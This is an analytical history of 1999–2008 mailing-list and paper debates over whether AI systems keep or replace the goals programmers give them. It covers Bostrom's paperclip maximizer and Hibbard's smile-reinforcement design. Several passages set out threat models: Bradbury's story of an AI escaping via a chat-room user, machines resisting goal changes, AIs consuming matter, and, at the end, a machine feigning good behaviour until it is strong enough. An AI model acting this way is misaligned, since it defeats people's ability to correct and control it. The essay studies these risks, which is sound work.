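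Yudkowsky went further on 25 February, writing that goals were "*entirely unnecessary*" and that superintelligences probably would not have goal systems. He thought that having goals as separate mental objects was a quirk of human minds that an AI could do without. Its choices would follow from its knowledge and rules of thumb, and would change as it became more intelligent. So he thought his superintelligences would pay little attention to the goals they started with.

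Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so anything that behaves intelligently has goals by definition. It need not have emotions, since a cold military commander can set out to defeat an enemy without feeling anything. Much of this disagreement is about the word "goals". Yudkowsky was denying that an AI needs a separate component labelled "goals", while Bostrom meant goals in the behavioural sense, which an AI could have without that component. The difference still matters to the objection, because programmers who know of no goal component would have no obvious place to put the goals they want to last.

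### Why a machine might keep its values

Brown had predicted that a superintelligence would eventually decide that some of its fundamental values needed amending. Bostrom asked what criteria it would use to decide this. When Brown imagined it improving its goal system, Bostrom asked, "Improve according to what standard?"

Suppose a machine runs a hospital, and its only final goal is to cure as many patients as possible. It could rewrite itself to care only about how many patients it admits. It predicts that it will cure 900 patients this year if it keeps its current goal and 600 if it makes the change. After the change, it would be satisfied with high admissions. But it has to decide beforehand, while it still judges outcomes by the number of cures, so it keeps its current goal.

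Bostrom held that agents do not rationally change their fundamental values, his term for final goals, although they may change their minds about how to serve them. He made an exception for what he called the mind-scan situation. Such an exception could arise if other agents could read a machine's values and would help it only if it had different ones, because changing its values might then serve the ones it already had. Bostrom developed the general argument in a 2012 paper.

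The argument rules out only deliberate changes. A machine might still alter its goals by mistake, or lose part of them when it moves them into a new design. Brown raised this possibility, writing that a self-improving AI might translate its values as best it could while completely changing the mechanism that interprets them. Bostrom replied that he did not count new decision-making methods as changes in fundamental values. That is fair if the translation succeeds, but it can succeed only if the machine can identify what its old values refer to in its new way of representing the world.

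A machine that keeps its values is not necessarily safe. If the hospital's engineers had mistakenly set admissions as the goal and later tried to replace it with cures, the same reasoning would give the machine a reason to prefer its original goal. In the December exchange, Yudkowsky had asked Bostrom what would happen if people got the moral system wrong. Bostrom replied, "Then possibly we're fucked," though he thought safeguards could reduce the risk, such as a clause allowing humans to overrule other laws by democratic decision.

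Michael Lorrey, another member, treated resistance to change as an advantage. In a passage that Brown quoted on 25 February, Lorrey cited experiments in which electrical impulses to the brain made people move, and they then insisted that they had decided to. He expected an AI to regard its built-in directives as part of itself in the same way, and to defend them against removal. When Brown asked how any control could survive in a machine that rewrote itself, Lorrey (1999), in *Posthuman mind control*, suggested putting its conscience in a "blind spot" that it could not directly manipulate. New experience would add to the conscience, and everything accumulated there would vote on every decision, so that new lessons could not easily wipe out old ones. But a conscience protected from the machine would need a protected way for people to correct it, and Lorrey did not describe one.

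### Which values are fundamental?

Yudkowsky offered himself as a counterexample. On 27 February he wrote that his entire moral system had twice collapsed and rebuilt itself within five seconds, each time after he read a single sentence. The next day he said that his fundamental values had changed from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a singularity, and finally to doing what is right. He argued that people change their fundamental values whenever they change religion. If Bostrom replied that the old values were never truly fundamental, Yudkowsky said, then an AI's goal of making people happy might not be either.

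This was a serious difficulty for Bostrom, who had said he was almost tempted to define a fundamental value as a preference one would not want to change. That definition makes his claim true of every agent, but engineers cannot tell whether they have given a machine a fundamental value until they see whether the machine keeps it.

On 1 March, Bostrom answered that values can change without a rational decision, as they may at puberty, and that people are often not driven by the values they profess. He said people may also discover that two of their supposedly fundamental values conflict, and settle on a weighted combination. Yudkowsky asked why the same would not happen to one of Bostrom's AIs, and demanded a definition in terms of parts of the mind.

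Bostrom responded on 3 March with an imaginary robot, RatioBot, that lives on a computer screen. RatioBot has a long list of possible states of its world, each with a numerical value. A module simulates every sequence of actions up to ten moves ahead, and the robot carries out the one that leads to the highest-valued state. RatioBotII also has a planning module that looks further ahead and sets subgoals, which are instrumental to the fundamental values on the list.

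In RatioBot's case, an engineer can point to the list, so "fundamental" has a meaning that does not depend on whether the value changes. The example does not show that a more capable machine's values would last, since RatioBot cannot edit its list and is very unlike a human mind. Yudkowsky objected that people have fixed innate desires but also purposes, which can override those desires and which people revise when they stop believing the justification. Bostrom agreed that human minds do not work like RatioBot. Nobody yet had a design for an AI, and whether it would work more like the robot or more like a person depended on that design.

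Yudkowsky conceded in turn that it would be a considerable time before logic forced an AI to give up the goal of doing what is right, though he expected it to give up any more specific goal. Bostrom thought this goal was close to the empty instruction to do whatever is best. By this stage both men accepted that an AI might keep a very general goal for a long time, but they disagreed about whether people could give that goal specific content, such as respect for human rights, and expect the content to last.

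They also disagreed about selection. Bostrom had suggested that buyers would favour nice robots, so the factories that made them would multiply. But he feared that competition could produce selfish AIs that would exterminate people and take their resources. Yudkowsky asked who would be dumb enough to build an AI that wanted to survive, reproduce and compete with its children. Bostrom suspected that many people would, and added that such a mindset could evolve even if nobody built it in, provided AIs passed on variations to their successors. His point about evolution also counts against Zador and LeCun's later, evolutionary version of the objection, because it concerns what would happen once AIs began to copy themselves.

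In March 1999 Yudkowsky held that any goals people programmed into an AI would be wrong, and that the AI would eventually replace those goals whatever people did to prevent it. Bostrom replied on 4 March that this was "an open question", and that with enough care people could probably avoid mistakes that would lead AIs to attack them. Yudkowsky did not expect a superintelligence to be hostile. He was content to let minds greater than human make their own judgements, though he said he would oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity. He gave up this confidence in the following years, when he began to design what he called Friendly AI.

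## The objection in list members' own words, October 1999 to September 2000

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued about whether a superintelligence would keep the goals people gave it. Other subscribers to the Extropians list thought they didn't need to worry about this, because nobody would give a machine a dangerous goal.

### Who would program a wish to dominate?

In a discussion about technophobes, someone asked who was going to program AIs with "base motivations" such as a wish for dominance, and then give them the means to act on it, adding, "Not me or anyone sane, that's for sure." Matt Gingell quoted this without a name when he replied on 21 October 1999. Another member, Robert Bradbury, quoted it again a few hours later under the words "Perhaps Rob?". He probably meant Rob Harris, who that summer had been posting from a Bournemouth council address and asking for "real discussion about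 reality". The guess is reasonable because Harris argued the same way under his own name in November.

Gingell agreed with part of the argument. He wrote that people have a sex drive and a survival instinct because of their evolutionary history, and that an engineered brain need not have anything similar. But he also accepted Yudkowsky's view that it is incoherent to think anyone can hard-wire high-level beliefs or motivations. He thought designers choose only which behaviour the machine's feedback will strengthen or weaken. People, for example, dislike being burned, so they learn to test the shower before getting in.

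An invented example illustrates how much this leaves undecided. A designer penalises a learning machine 10 points for each scald, and one shower in five is scalding, so the machine loses 2 points on average by stepping straight in. Testing the water first avoids scalds and loses it only half a point for the effort, so it learns to do that, although nobody told it to. But it loses no points by staying out of the bathroom, and a machine that discovers this will stop washing unless the designer also thought to reward it for being clean.

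Gingell's account counts against the motive claim if "supplied" means written down or intended. It is a weaker objection to Samuel's reading, because a machine that avoids the shower is still pursuing the supplied aim of avoiding scalds. Gingell gave no example of a machine that came to value, for its own sake, something its designer had not rewarded. He was also fairly hopeful about the method. He saw no obvious limit to how complex the criteria for reward could be, and imagined a second AI that would act as a conscience and reward or punish the first, though someone would still have to design that second AI correctly.

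### Spam filters and systems built from the bottom up

Bradbury (1999), in *AI motivations & Self-rewiring*, thought the danger depended on how people built the machine. He said he could program or evolve an agent to screen spam, and it would have no motive to dominate him. He was also relaxed about any intelligence designed "top down", or developed from the bottom up within constraints. He worried about unconstrained bottom-up systems, and described how one might escape. It persuades an unsuspecting person in a chat room to download a program, which runs on an insecure computer, breaks into the secure network around the AI and removes the locks that stop the AI from modifying itself.

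Bradbury's story is some evidence against the safety claim, since it shows how a lock can fail if the machine can talk to people. But he didn't explain why the system would want to get rid of its locks, so the story doesn't address the motive claim. Harris could have replied that a machine would never try this unless somebody had given it a reason.

As a safeguard, Bradbury wanted the machine to need the approval of sentient beings before modifying itself. He thought that trying to change its goals or constraints without approval should be like holding a hand in a fire.

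Gingell disagreed the next day. He did not count a spam filter as AI, since it could work from word frequencies, the sender's address and the use of capitals, and he thought it misguided to talk about its motives. He defined intelligence as the ability to learn completely new skills and develop behaviour the designer had not anticipated. Such a system keeps taking in data and adding to its abilities, so he thought its behaviour would be inherently bottom-up. If so, Bradbury's reassurance covers fewer machines as machines become more capable. Gingell went too far in contrasting behaviour that "emerges" with behaviour that the original program determines. As Turing had explained, a learning machine can follow fixed rules throughout. The designer cannot foresee the result because it also depends on data the designer has not seen.

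Gingell's case against requiring approval is weaker. He said it would cripple the machine, like forbidding a child to read, or making people ask permission to remember any conclusion that might affect what they did later. But Bradbury could have required approval only for changes to goals and constraints. Samuel's draughts program learned to beat him by revising its weights while its goal of winning stayed fixed. Limiting approval in this way requires the machine's goals to be stored separately from what it learns, which may be impossible in a system that acquires its skills and preferences together.

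Gingell also asked whether Bradbury couldn't hold his hand in a fire if the stakes were high enough. Suppose the machine expects to gain *G* from changing its goals and the penalty is *P*. It will make the change whenever

$$G > P.$$

A penalty of 1,000 points prevents a change worth 900 but not one worth 1,100. The designer would therefore have to know the most the machine could ever expect to gain.

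### Harris on motives made by hand

The argument resumed on 23 November, when Ross Finlayson proposed hard-wiring every AI with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He also wanted to confine AIs to a "sandbox", a restricted area where a program can run without affecting the rest of the computer. John Thomas replied by citing Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, in which benign machines have orders to serve people and guard them from harm. The machines interpret these orders so strictly that they remove all risk from human life and make it meaningless.

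Harris (1999) objected on 24 November that people who build a system to perform a task "have to tell it what to do - not what NOT to do". He said that nothing starts out doing everything and then needs to be restricted to one task. He thought people imagined AI this way because they were thinking of themselves. People believe they have free will, he wrote, yet they all choose to survive, gather resources, have sex and climb the social hierarchy.

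This is a fair description of ordinary software, which needs no rule against killing people. But it is a poor argument for the safety claim, because a machine that only follows instructions will ignore whatever they leave out. Wiener's bottle factory followed its owner's instructions and bankrupted him, though it had no motive to harm him.

Harris then explained why he thought software would not acquire human motives. In his account, the first chain of genetic material copied itself by bumping into nucleotides, the chemical units it needed for a new chain. By chance, a structure arose that made copying more efficient. The next generation then had to find the components of this structure as well as the nucleotides, and "so the quest for resources is born". Harris could not see how resources could mean anything to a program. He argued that people would have to write its motives by hand, as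 a fitness function.

A fitness function is the scoring rule in a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. The programmer begins with a varied population of candidate programs and scores each one. The computer discards the low scorers, copies the others with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Harris was right that a person usually writes the scoring rule. But the rule only determines which programs get copied, and programs that work differently inside can get the same score.

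Harris said that natural selection favoured whatever copied itself faster, but the human motives he listed include climbing the social hierarchy, which most people do not do in order to copy their genes. If selection for copying can produce a desire for status, selection for a score that somebody wrote might also produce motives other than raising that score. Only experiments could show whether this happens in software, and nobody in the exchange described one.

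Harris also thought it would be pointless to create a program that tried to survive. It would succeed, he wrote, "Until I pull the plug." This is convincing for a program on his own computer, but Wiener had already pointed out that people may not realise in time that they need to intervene. Harris concluded that any malevolent program threatening humanity would be no more intelligent than Microsoft Word, and that its creator would be "a complete idiot" who could more easily have made a big bomb. On 14 December, he wrote that anyone who built an AI capable of considering human extermination, and gave it the means, would have to be a "nutter". He also complained that most people on the list had no academic experience of AI. His remarks about idiots and nutters address the fear that somebody will build a murderous machine on purpose, but not the fear that sensible people will build a dangerous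 one by mistake.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Harris's November post within three hours and began with "Hear, hear!" He agreed that it was a fallacy to imagine a general motive that designers must restrict. He compared this fallacy to a belief in general reasoning, which he thought had kept AI researchers from studying how minds handle particular subjects.

But Harris had also dismissed the idea that "seed AI" might become humanity's nemesis, on the grounds that it was analogous to the evolution of life. Yudkowsky, who had invented the term, explained that it meant an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its architecture. Such an AI would make itself more intelligent, use that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or could create nanotechnology. Harris said he had met the term on a philosophy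 list and taken it for a "flash term" for artificial life.

Yudkowsky's correction refutes Harris's argument as it applies to seed AI. An AI that redesigns itself does not need to reproduce or compete with rivals, so it does not matter whether programs can evolve a need for resources. But the correction does not show that a seed AI would acquire motives nobody had supplied, or that it would be dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote that he was certainly not worrying about one becoming a nemesis. Neither man was afraid, but their reasons were incompatible. Harris expected machines to have only the motives people gave them, whereas Yudkowsky had told Bostrom in the spring that a superintelligence would replace those motives with better ones.

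The night before Harris's post, Finlayson had suggested how resources might matter to a program. He imagined a huge distributed AI that pressed people to build more computers. When computers and people began to compete for scarce materials, the AI might decide that it was better off without humans using so much steel for their cars, and eliminate them once it controlled enough robots. This scenario requires only a goal that more computers would help the AI reach, not evolution, though Finlayson did not say what the goal would be. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would give an AI access to everything.

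In *AI and Asimov's Laws*, Glen Finney (1999), a different man from Hal Finney, wrote that the answer depended on whether the AI could upgrade itself. He thought people could build motivational bars into an AI that could not upgrade itself, and that the vast majority of such machines would be on humanity's side. A seed AI, which could upgrade itself, might easily discard its bars, or they might cause severe problems when it tried to upgrade. He proposed giving it broad predispositions and then enough experience of human culture to develop a conscience. Yudkowsky replied that the first AI "smart enough to matter" would be a seed AI, because any other method would take at least another twenty years and hundreds or thousands of times as much labour. If Yudkowsky was right, the machines Harris had accurately described would not matter much. But Yudkowsky offered little evidence for this engineering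 forecast.

### A chess program and a celibate priest

On 25 November, Hal Finney discussed Yudkowsky's hope that superintelligences would discover an absolute morality and follow it. Finney worried that if no such morality existed, they might come up with selfish aims, much as people do. In *absolute morality? ha! free will? pnyah!*, Harris (1999) replied, "No way do we develop our own goals." He argued that a chess program that takes a piece is only following its program to win, even if the decision seems spontaneous. Its creator strictly defined this "root motivation", which is "therefore completely invariable". He thought the same was true of people's base motivations.

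Samuel had also traced a machine's intentions back to its programmer, but Harris's conclusion that the original goal can never change does not follow from this. One line of a program can define a number exactly and the next line can replace it. Bradbury pointed out that a chess program has no access to its base motivations but people perhaps do, giving the example of a celibate priest who has overridden the goal of procreating. Bradbury thought an AI would need access to its own source code to adopt a morality it had discovered, and he asked how anyone could then stop it from worshipping "some false god".

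Access lets an AI change its goals, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to do so. Bostrom had argued in February that an agent will usually want to keep its final goals, because it judges any change by its current goals. Harris could also have said that the priest was serving some other base motivation, such as a desire for approval. But he would then have had to answer Robert Owen's question about how people resolve conflicts between base motivations, such as protecting others and preserving themselves. A chess program whose only goal is to win has no such conflicts, but when an agent has several motives, nobody can tell from a list of them which will prevail, even if each is fixed.

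Harris had been less certain in August, when he wrote that enhanced humans would choose their own motivations and later choose again. The influence of the original human motives would diminish with each choice but probably never quite disappear, like dirt in a shirt washed many times. If that can happen to enhanced humans, he needed to explain why it could not happen to a program that rewrote itself.

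He also left the more alarming part of Hal Finney's post unanswered. Finney thought the worst outcome would be for Yudkowsky to give superintelligences the single goal of finding absolute morality. If they failed, they would need to become smarter, so they would turn all available matter into computers and wipe out the human race. After consuming half the galaxy, they would decide that there was no absolute morality and commit suicide. "Oops," Finney added. Bradbury found the suicide doubtful "unless programmed in", which repeats the motive claim, and suggested that they might play for a trillion years instead. He was not too worried about human extinction either. He thought there was some astronomical evidence that superintelligences already existed, and if so, they had evidently left humanity's resources alone.

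Finney's superintelligences destroy humanity without developing any final goal of their own. Someone has told them to look for absolute morality, and they want more computers only to help them find it. Even if Harris is right about where goals come from, people would still die. In the story, therefore, the motive claim holds on Samuel's reading but the safety claim fails, as in Wiener's bottle factory example. The story does assume that the machines could take all that matter to build computers, and that nobody had given them a second goal, such as keeping people alive.

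### Poley: intelligence is not motivation

The second cluster of posts comes from a September 2000 thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?" Early that month, Yudkowsky had answered that an AI would be friendly because its programmers had made it so. On 25 September, Franklin Wayne Poley, who had given hundreds of IQ tests and helped to develop one, asked how the profile of a transhuman machine would differ from a person's. Yudkowsky replied with a list of abilities and did not mention motives. He said the machine would get top marks on every test, beat people at chess, Go and poker, win debates and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

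Poley gave his own view that day, writing that "intelligence is not motivation". He was replying to a 1997 book by the cybernetics researcher Kevin Warwick. He took the book to argue that less intelligent beings would not keep governing more intelligent ones, though he accidentally typed this the wrong way round. Poley wrote that an AI able to compete with humans has no "wants" except "those capabilities it is given".

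This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine will want power just because it is clever. But if intelligence does not produce a desire for power, it does not produce kindness either, so an AI's intelligence is no reason to trust it. Poley also treated wants and capabilities as the same thing, but a programmer who gives a machine the capability to learn has not chosen everything it will learn to pursue.

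Unlike Harris, Poley did not conclude that people were safe. He pointed out that nobody feels threatened by a $5 calculator, although it is better at arithmetic than people. But he thought the public would want to know how anyone proposed to control an AI that had mobility, autonomy and genetic algorithms. J. R. Molloy replied that microbes still control humans in a sense, through characteristics humans inherited from them. Poley answered that he meant control in the practical sense, as with a train or a nuclear power plant. Poley's position is more careful than Harris's, since a reactor needs a control system even though it has no goals. When Molloy said the US military was already spending millions on AI, Poley called this a possible "nightmare" and imagined machines working on military science 24 hours a day.

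### Leitl and Schrödinger's equation

Poley then argued that a machine would act according to its programming, so people who programmed a friendly or unfriendly AI would get what they had programmed. Eugene Leitl quoted this on 28 September, replied that Poley also acted according to his programming, and asked whether knowing this let Poley predict his own actions. Leitl agreed that computers only do what people have programmed them to do, but said this statement had "about the same amount of predictive power" as saying that matter only follows Schrödinger's equation.

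Schrödinger's equation is the basic law of how a quantum system changes over time:

$$i\hbar\,\frac{\partial \psi}{\partial t} = \hat{H}\psi.$$

Here $\psi$ describes the state of the system, $\hat{H}$ represents its energy, and $\hbar$ is a constant of nature. In principle the equation applies to every atom in an animal cell. But fully describing *n* particles generally requires $2^n$ numbers, even if the particles are simplified to have only two possible states each. For 300 particles this is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and a cell contains trillions of atoms. Biologists therefore cannot predict what a cell will do by solving the equation. Leitl thought the saying about computers was equally useless for predicting a complex, adaptive AI, though he noted that nobody had yet built one.

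Leitl was right that the execution claim, which is true of every program, does not let anyone foresee what a particular machine will do. But people can often predict a system's behavior without deriving it from the system's basic laws. Biologists predict a good deal about cells, and engineers can test a program or limit what it can affect. Leitl made such a prediction himself. He thought that driving a car took no more than a bee's brain, and he did not expect a self-driving car to plot with other cars. His comparison also doesn't show that an unpredictable machine would acquire new final goals.

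Leitl also answered the claim that people who program a friendly AI will get one. He joked that they need only write Asimov's laws in a little Prolog, a logic programming language, "with a little help from Santa's elves and a few goblins". Even if a machine would faithfully carry out a friendly program, somebody would first have to know how to write one.

In the passage that Leitl quoted, Poley wrote that if people gave machines a lot of autonomy, and "genetic programs" that took them where nobody could anticipate, the result would still accord with the programming, "and heaven help all of us". He also conceded that AI machines can get out of control just as other machines can. He thus still held that machines follow their programming, but did not infer from this that they are safe. Leitl replied, "Then we agree." He thought that useful AI had to be flexible and that flexible AI could be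 dangerous.

Samantha Atkins went further, in a message that Molloy quoted the same day. She wrote that preprogrammed, immutable robotic behaviour does not exist, and that since people cannot program humans to be always friendly, they would have far less chance with truly smart robots. Simple robots do have preprogrammed, immutable behaviour. Her comparison with humans is also weak, because nobody designs a human brain, whereas the designers of an AI could at least try to make it friendly. Molloy answered that "we won't know until we try". Trying is reasonable if people can correct a failed attempt, but it would be a bad way to find out whether a superintelligence was friendly.

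### Programs that copy themselves

In a message that Molloy quoted on 29 September, Leitl also argued that AIs would immediately run short of hardware and have to compete for it, because they could copy themselves much faster than anyone could add more. The less fit would go to "the great bit bucket in the sky", meaning they would be deleted.

Suppose a program doubles its numbers every hour on a network with room for 1,000 copies. Ten doublings of a single copy make 1,024, so the network would be full within ten hours. After that, a new copy could run only if an old one stopped. If the copies varied slightly and passed on their differences, those better at keeping their place would become more common, although nobody had programmed them to want to survive.

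This answers Harris's question about how resources could matter to software. Programs need memory and processing time, and when these run short, competition selects among the programs without anyone writing a fitness function. Like Bostrom's remark the year before that selfishness could evolve among AIs, this counts against the evolutionary version of the objection. But the argument works only if people let programs copy themselves with variations and fail to stop them. It also doesn't show that the programs would harm people, unless they competed with people for resources or resisted being deleted.

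## Friendly AI and the literal machine, 2000 to 2008

Three weeks before Poley and Leitl argued about programming, Jon Reeves asked in the same thread why an AI would want to be *unfriendly*. He argued that exterminating or enslaving several billion people would take even a superintelligence considerable time and energy, and he could not see what motive it would have. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, replied on 7 September that it would have none. He said the possibility under discussion was that a superintelligence would see no particular difference between humans and other matter, and would "use us for spare parts".

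Most of the objection still holds under this answer. Like the superintelligences in Hal Finney's story, the machine destroys people because it can use the material they are made of, and its code makes no exception for them.

Reeves had also suggested that a superintelligence would value diversity, as most intelligent beings do. Yudkowsky called this anthropomorphism, since the only intelligent beings Reeves could have had in mind were humans. He asked why "an arbitrary piece of source code" would start valuing diversity. If Reeves derived this from some further goal, such as making the universe a shinier place, Yudkowsky argued, he would have to explain how that goal got into the code. Friendliness to humans, Yudkowsky wrote, would be there because "the programming team put it there."

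Harris could have written that sentence the year before. He took comfort from the idea that machines have only the motives people give them. Yudkowsky treated the same execution claim as a reason to worry, because it meant that a machine would have no kindness either unless somebody managed to program it.

In early 1999 Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to replace whatever goals people gave it. By September 2000 he had at least stopped relying on intelligence to supply better goals. He came closest to explaining the change in *Two draft papers*, a message he sent to several mailing lists in June 2006, which described a mistake he had "lingered in for some years" (Yudkowsky, 2006). The mistake was to judge how stupid an outcome is by how far it falls from what people want, and so to assume that an intelligent machine would avoid it. He did not say which years he meant, but the description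 fits his earlier confidence that a greater mind would find better goals.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in which Yudkowsky (2001), a research fellow there, described at near book length how to build a benevolent machine. He defined Friendly AI as AI that would benefit people and not harm them, even after it could make plans in the real world and had perhaps improved far beyond human ability. He ruled out any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a solution would fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that people could not restrain an AI by force, so safety had to come from the AI's goals.

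The programmers could not list the right action for every situation, so the AI would have to work out subgoals for itself. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favour the right and the Sinisters the left, but both want to minimise accidents in order to protect human life. They disagree only about the facts. A Friendly traffic controller would share their final goal and choose whichever side turned out to be safer.

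The failures that the book names include the "non-malicious mistake" and the "subgoal stomp". The traffic controller makes a non-malicious mistake if it miscounts the accidents and sends cars to the more dangerous side while trying to prevent accidents. In a subgoal stomp, pursuing a means undermines the end it was meant to serve. Suppose the controller learns to keep traffic moving because queues cause collisions, and then keeps it moving past a school as the children come out. A controller that recalculated the value of moving traffic from the expected number of accidents would stop the cars, but one that had come to value moving traffic in itself would not.

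This second controller is a problem for Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are always the programmer's own or derived from them. Its goal of keeping traffic moving was at first derived from the programmer's goal, but no longer depends on it. Judged by its behaviour, the controller has acquired a final goal that nobody specified. Whether real machines would do this depends on how people build them, and in 2001 Yudkowsky had only a design to reason from.

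Yudkowsky was also more relaxed about literal-minded machines than he later became. He considered a sceptic who says that an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis would convert the Solar System into computers and exterminate humanity along the way. He replied that this story has emotional impact only because everyone in the audience, including the sceptic, knows that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. He argued that something complicated in people's heads makes such judgements, and that if somebody could build an AI that fully understood it, the design might not need compromises.

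Yudkowsky disowned much of this within five years. In a June 2006 message that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2006) quoted in *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky said he wanted links to the book redirected to a new chapter he was drafting. A week later he told Hibbard that he could not think of any positive proposal in the book that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard piece of probability theory. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other people's methods.

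### Bostrom's paperclips

The best-known example of a literal-minded machine, the paperclip maximizer, comes from Bostrom's short 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He used it to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. People rarely make willing slaves, he wrote, but a superintelligence could have the supergoal of serving humanity and feel no desire to revolt. It could equally have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would then resist any attempt to change that goal.

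Later in the paper, Bostrom imagined a well-meaning team making a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system. The result could be a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory did want bottles, whereas Bostrom's programmers wanted a philanthropic machine and gave it the paperclip goal by mistake.

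The example contradicts Pinker's later view that a destructive machine needs a malevolent designer. It also separates two meanings of "put in", since the paperclip goal follows from what the programmers wrote but not from what they intended. Bostrom did not say what sort of mistake could turn philanthropy into paperclips, and the example illustrates a possibility without giving evidence of how likely it is.

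He thought the choice of top goal was extremely important because the first superintelligence might be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to interfere and, as he had argued in 1999, would not deliberately give that goal up. But he also thought, as he had in 1999, that a superintelligence could help work out what people really meant. He wanted people to build it with great care and as soon as possible, since it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology.

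Yudkowsky later combined the paperclips with his point about spare parts. In 2016 he asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of several statements he denied. One, as Caplan (2016) quotes it, was that a paperclip maximiser "doesn't hate you", but you are made of atoms it can use for paperclips, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. Caplan readily agreed with another, that AIs are not "automatically nice".

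### Hibbard's smiling faces

In a 2001 journal article, Hibbard made a specific proposal for a safe machine. He thought laws like Asimov's were hopelessly ambiguous and wanted to give machines emotions instead. People would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values. The complex machines would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not, and would learn to predict what would make people happy. Hibbard described the primary emotion of such a machine as unconditional love for all humans.

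Hibbard and Yudkowsky began to argue about this on SL4, an email list for advanced discussion of the singularity. In May 2003, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting the role of politics in making AI safe. Yudkowsky responded by attacking the reinforcement design. He said that a drug could satisfy the machine's definition of happiness, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the design would appear to work as long as the machine lacked the means to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight.

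Hibbard replied that this described a crude reflex that had nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that human happiness goes with family life, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and that unhappiness goes with drug addiction and loneliness. He compared it to a baby, who at first loves its mother for warmth and milk and later values her for much richer reasons. He added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

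Hibbard's example assumes what he needed to show. He cared about his wife, and he could tell from the sound how she was. A machine that valued only the sound could have an equally good model of the world and use it to get the sound from a tape recorder.

In 2006 Yudkowsky's draft chapter replaced the mannequins with smiley faces. He imagined a neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, and asked whether it would count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligence with this network hard-wired as its values might tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, found this contradictory because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. He wrote that even simple neural networks could learn the difference, and accused Yudkowsky of preferring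 drama to reason.

### Telling things apart and sorting them

Yudkowsky answered on 12 June 2006 that a computer can trivially distinguish two pictures by checking whether they are identical. He said the difficulty is getting it to sort them into "smile" and "not a smile" as people would, because the pictures don't contain that information.

He gave the fullest version of the argument two years later. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, pointed out that a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images. Each way of sorting all the images into two groups is a different concept. In general, if there are *N* possible images and people have labelled *k* of them, the number of concepts that agree with every label is

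$$2^{N-k}.$$

An image two pixels on a side shows how this works. It has four pixels, so there are 16 possible images and $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible concepts, or ways to sort the images into two groups. After someone has labelled ten of the images, $2^6 = 64$ concepts still fit all the labels. They differ only on the six unlabelled images. Which one the machine learns depends on its *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others.

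Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classified all of another 100 photographs they had kept back. But when the Pentagon tested it on new pictures, it did no better than chance. The tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. In his 2006 messages, Yudkowsky wrote as though the network had existed. By 2008 he called the story a parable that "might or might not be fact", since he had never found an original source. The story explains the problem well but is not evidence that the problem is common.

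The counting argument proves that a learner's bias matters, but not that a machine's bias will differ from ours. People learn what a smile is from a tiny fraction of all possible images, and they mostly agree with one another, although the same astronomical number of concepts fits what they have seen. Hibbard relied on this agreement in his reply of 15 June. He wrote that there is a clear consensus among humans that a tiny molecular smiley face is not a human, and that an intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it were reinforced for agreeing with them.

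### Knowing is not caring

Even if Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would learn exactly what people mean by a smile, it would still matter where in the machine that knowledge was. Yudkowsky mocked the idea that the machine would know "That's not what we really mean" and act accordingly. He wrote that "The AI *is* the code," so nobody gives an AI its code to review and hand back if the code does the wrong thing.

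A hypothetical machine values each plan by the number of things that its original, hard-wired classifier will accept as smiles. It can please people and get 10,000 smiles, or manufacture tiny faces and get a billion. It has since learned enough about people to be certain they would reject the tiny faces, but it still prefers that plan because their opinion isn't part of the calculation.

People's opinions affect the machine's plans if they can still stop it. While it has only a one-in-a-million chance of getting away with making the tiny faces, that plan is expected to produce 1,000 smiles, and the machine will go on pleasing people. If the chance rises to one in a hundred, the expected number rises to ten million. Knowing better what people want would then help the machine judge how long to behave well. Yudkowsky had written that such an AI would seem to work while it pleased its programmers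 because it was too weak to produce smiles any other way. A reader of *Magical Categories* pointed out that those early smiles would be trivial compared with what the AI could produce later, so its overwhelming motive for behaving well would be to deceive the programmers.

This answers Hibbard's charge of contradiction as it applies to his 2001 design, because that design fixed the machine's values before the machine became intelligent. But Hibbard had already changed the design in a 2004 paper, which proposed two interacting processes. One would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be reinforced when people agreed with its judgements. The other would learn how to act, and would be reinforced when the first process judged people to be happy. In this design, the machine's growing knowledge of people would affect what it values.

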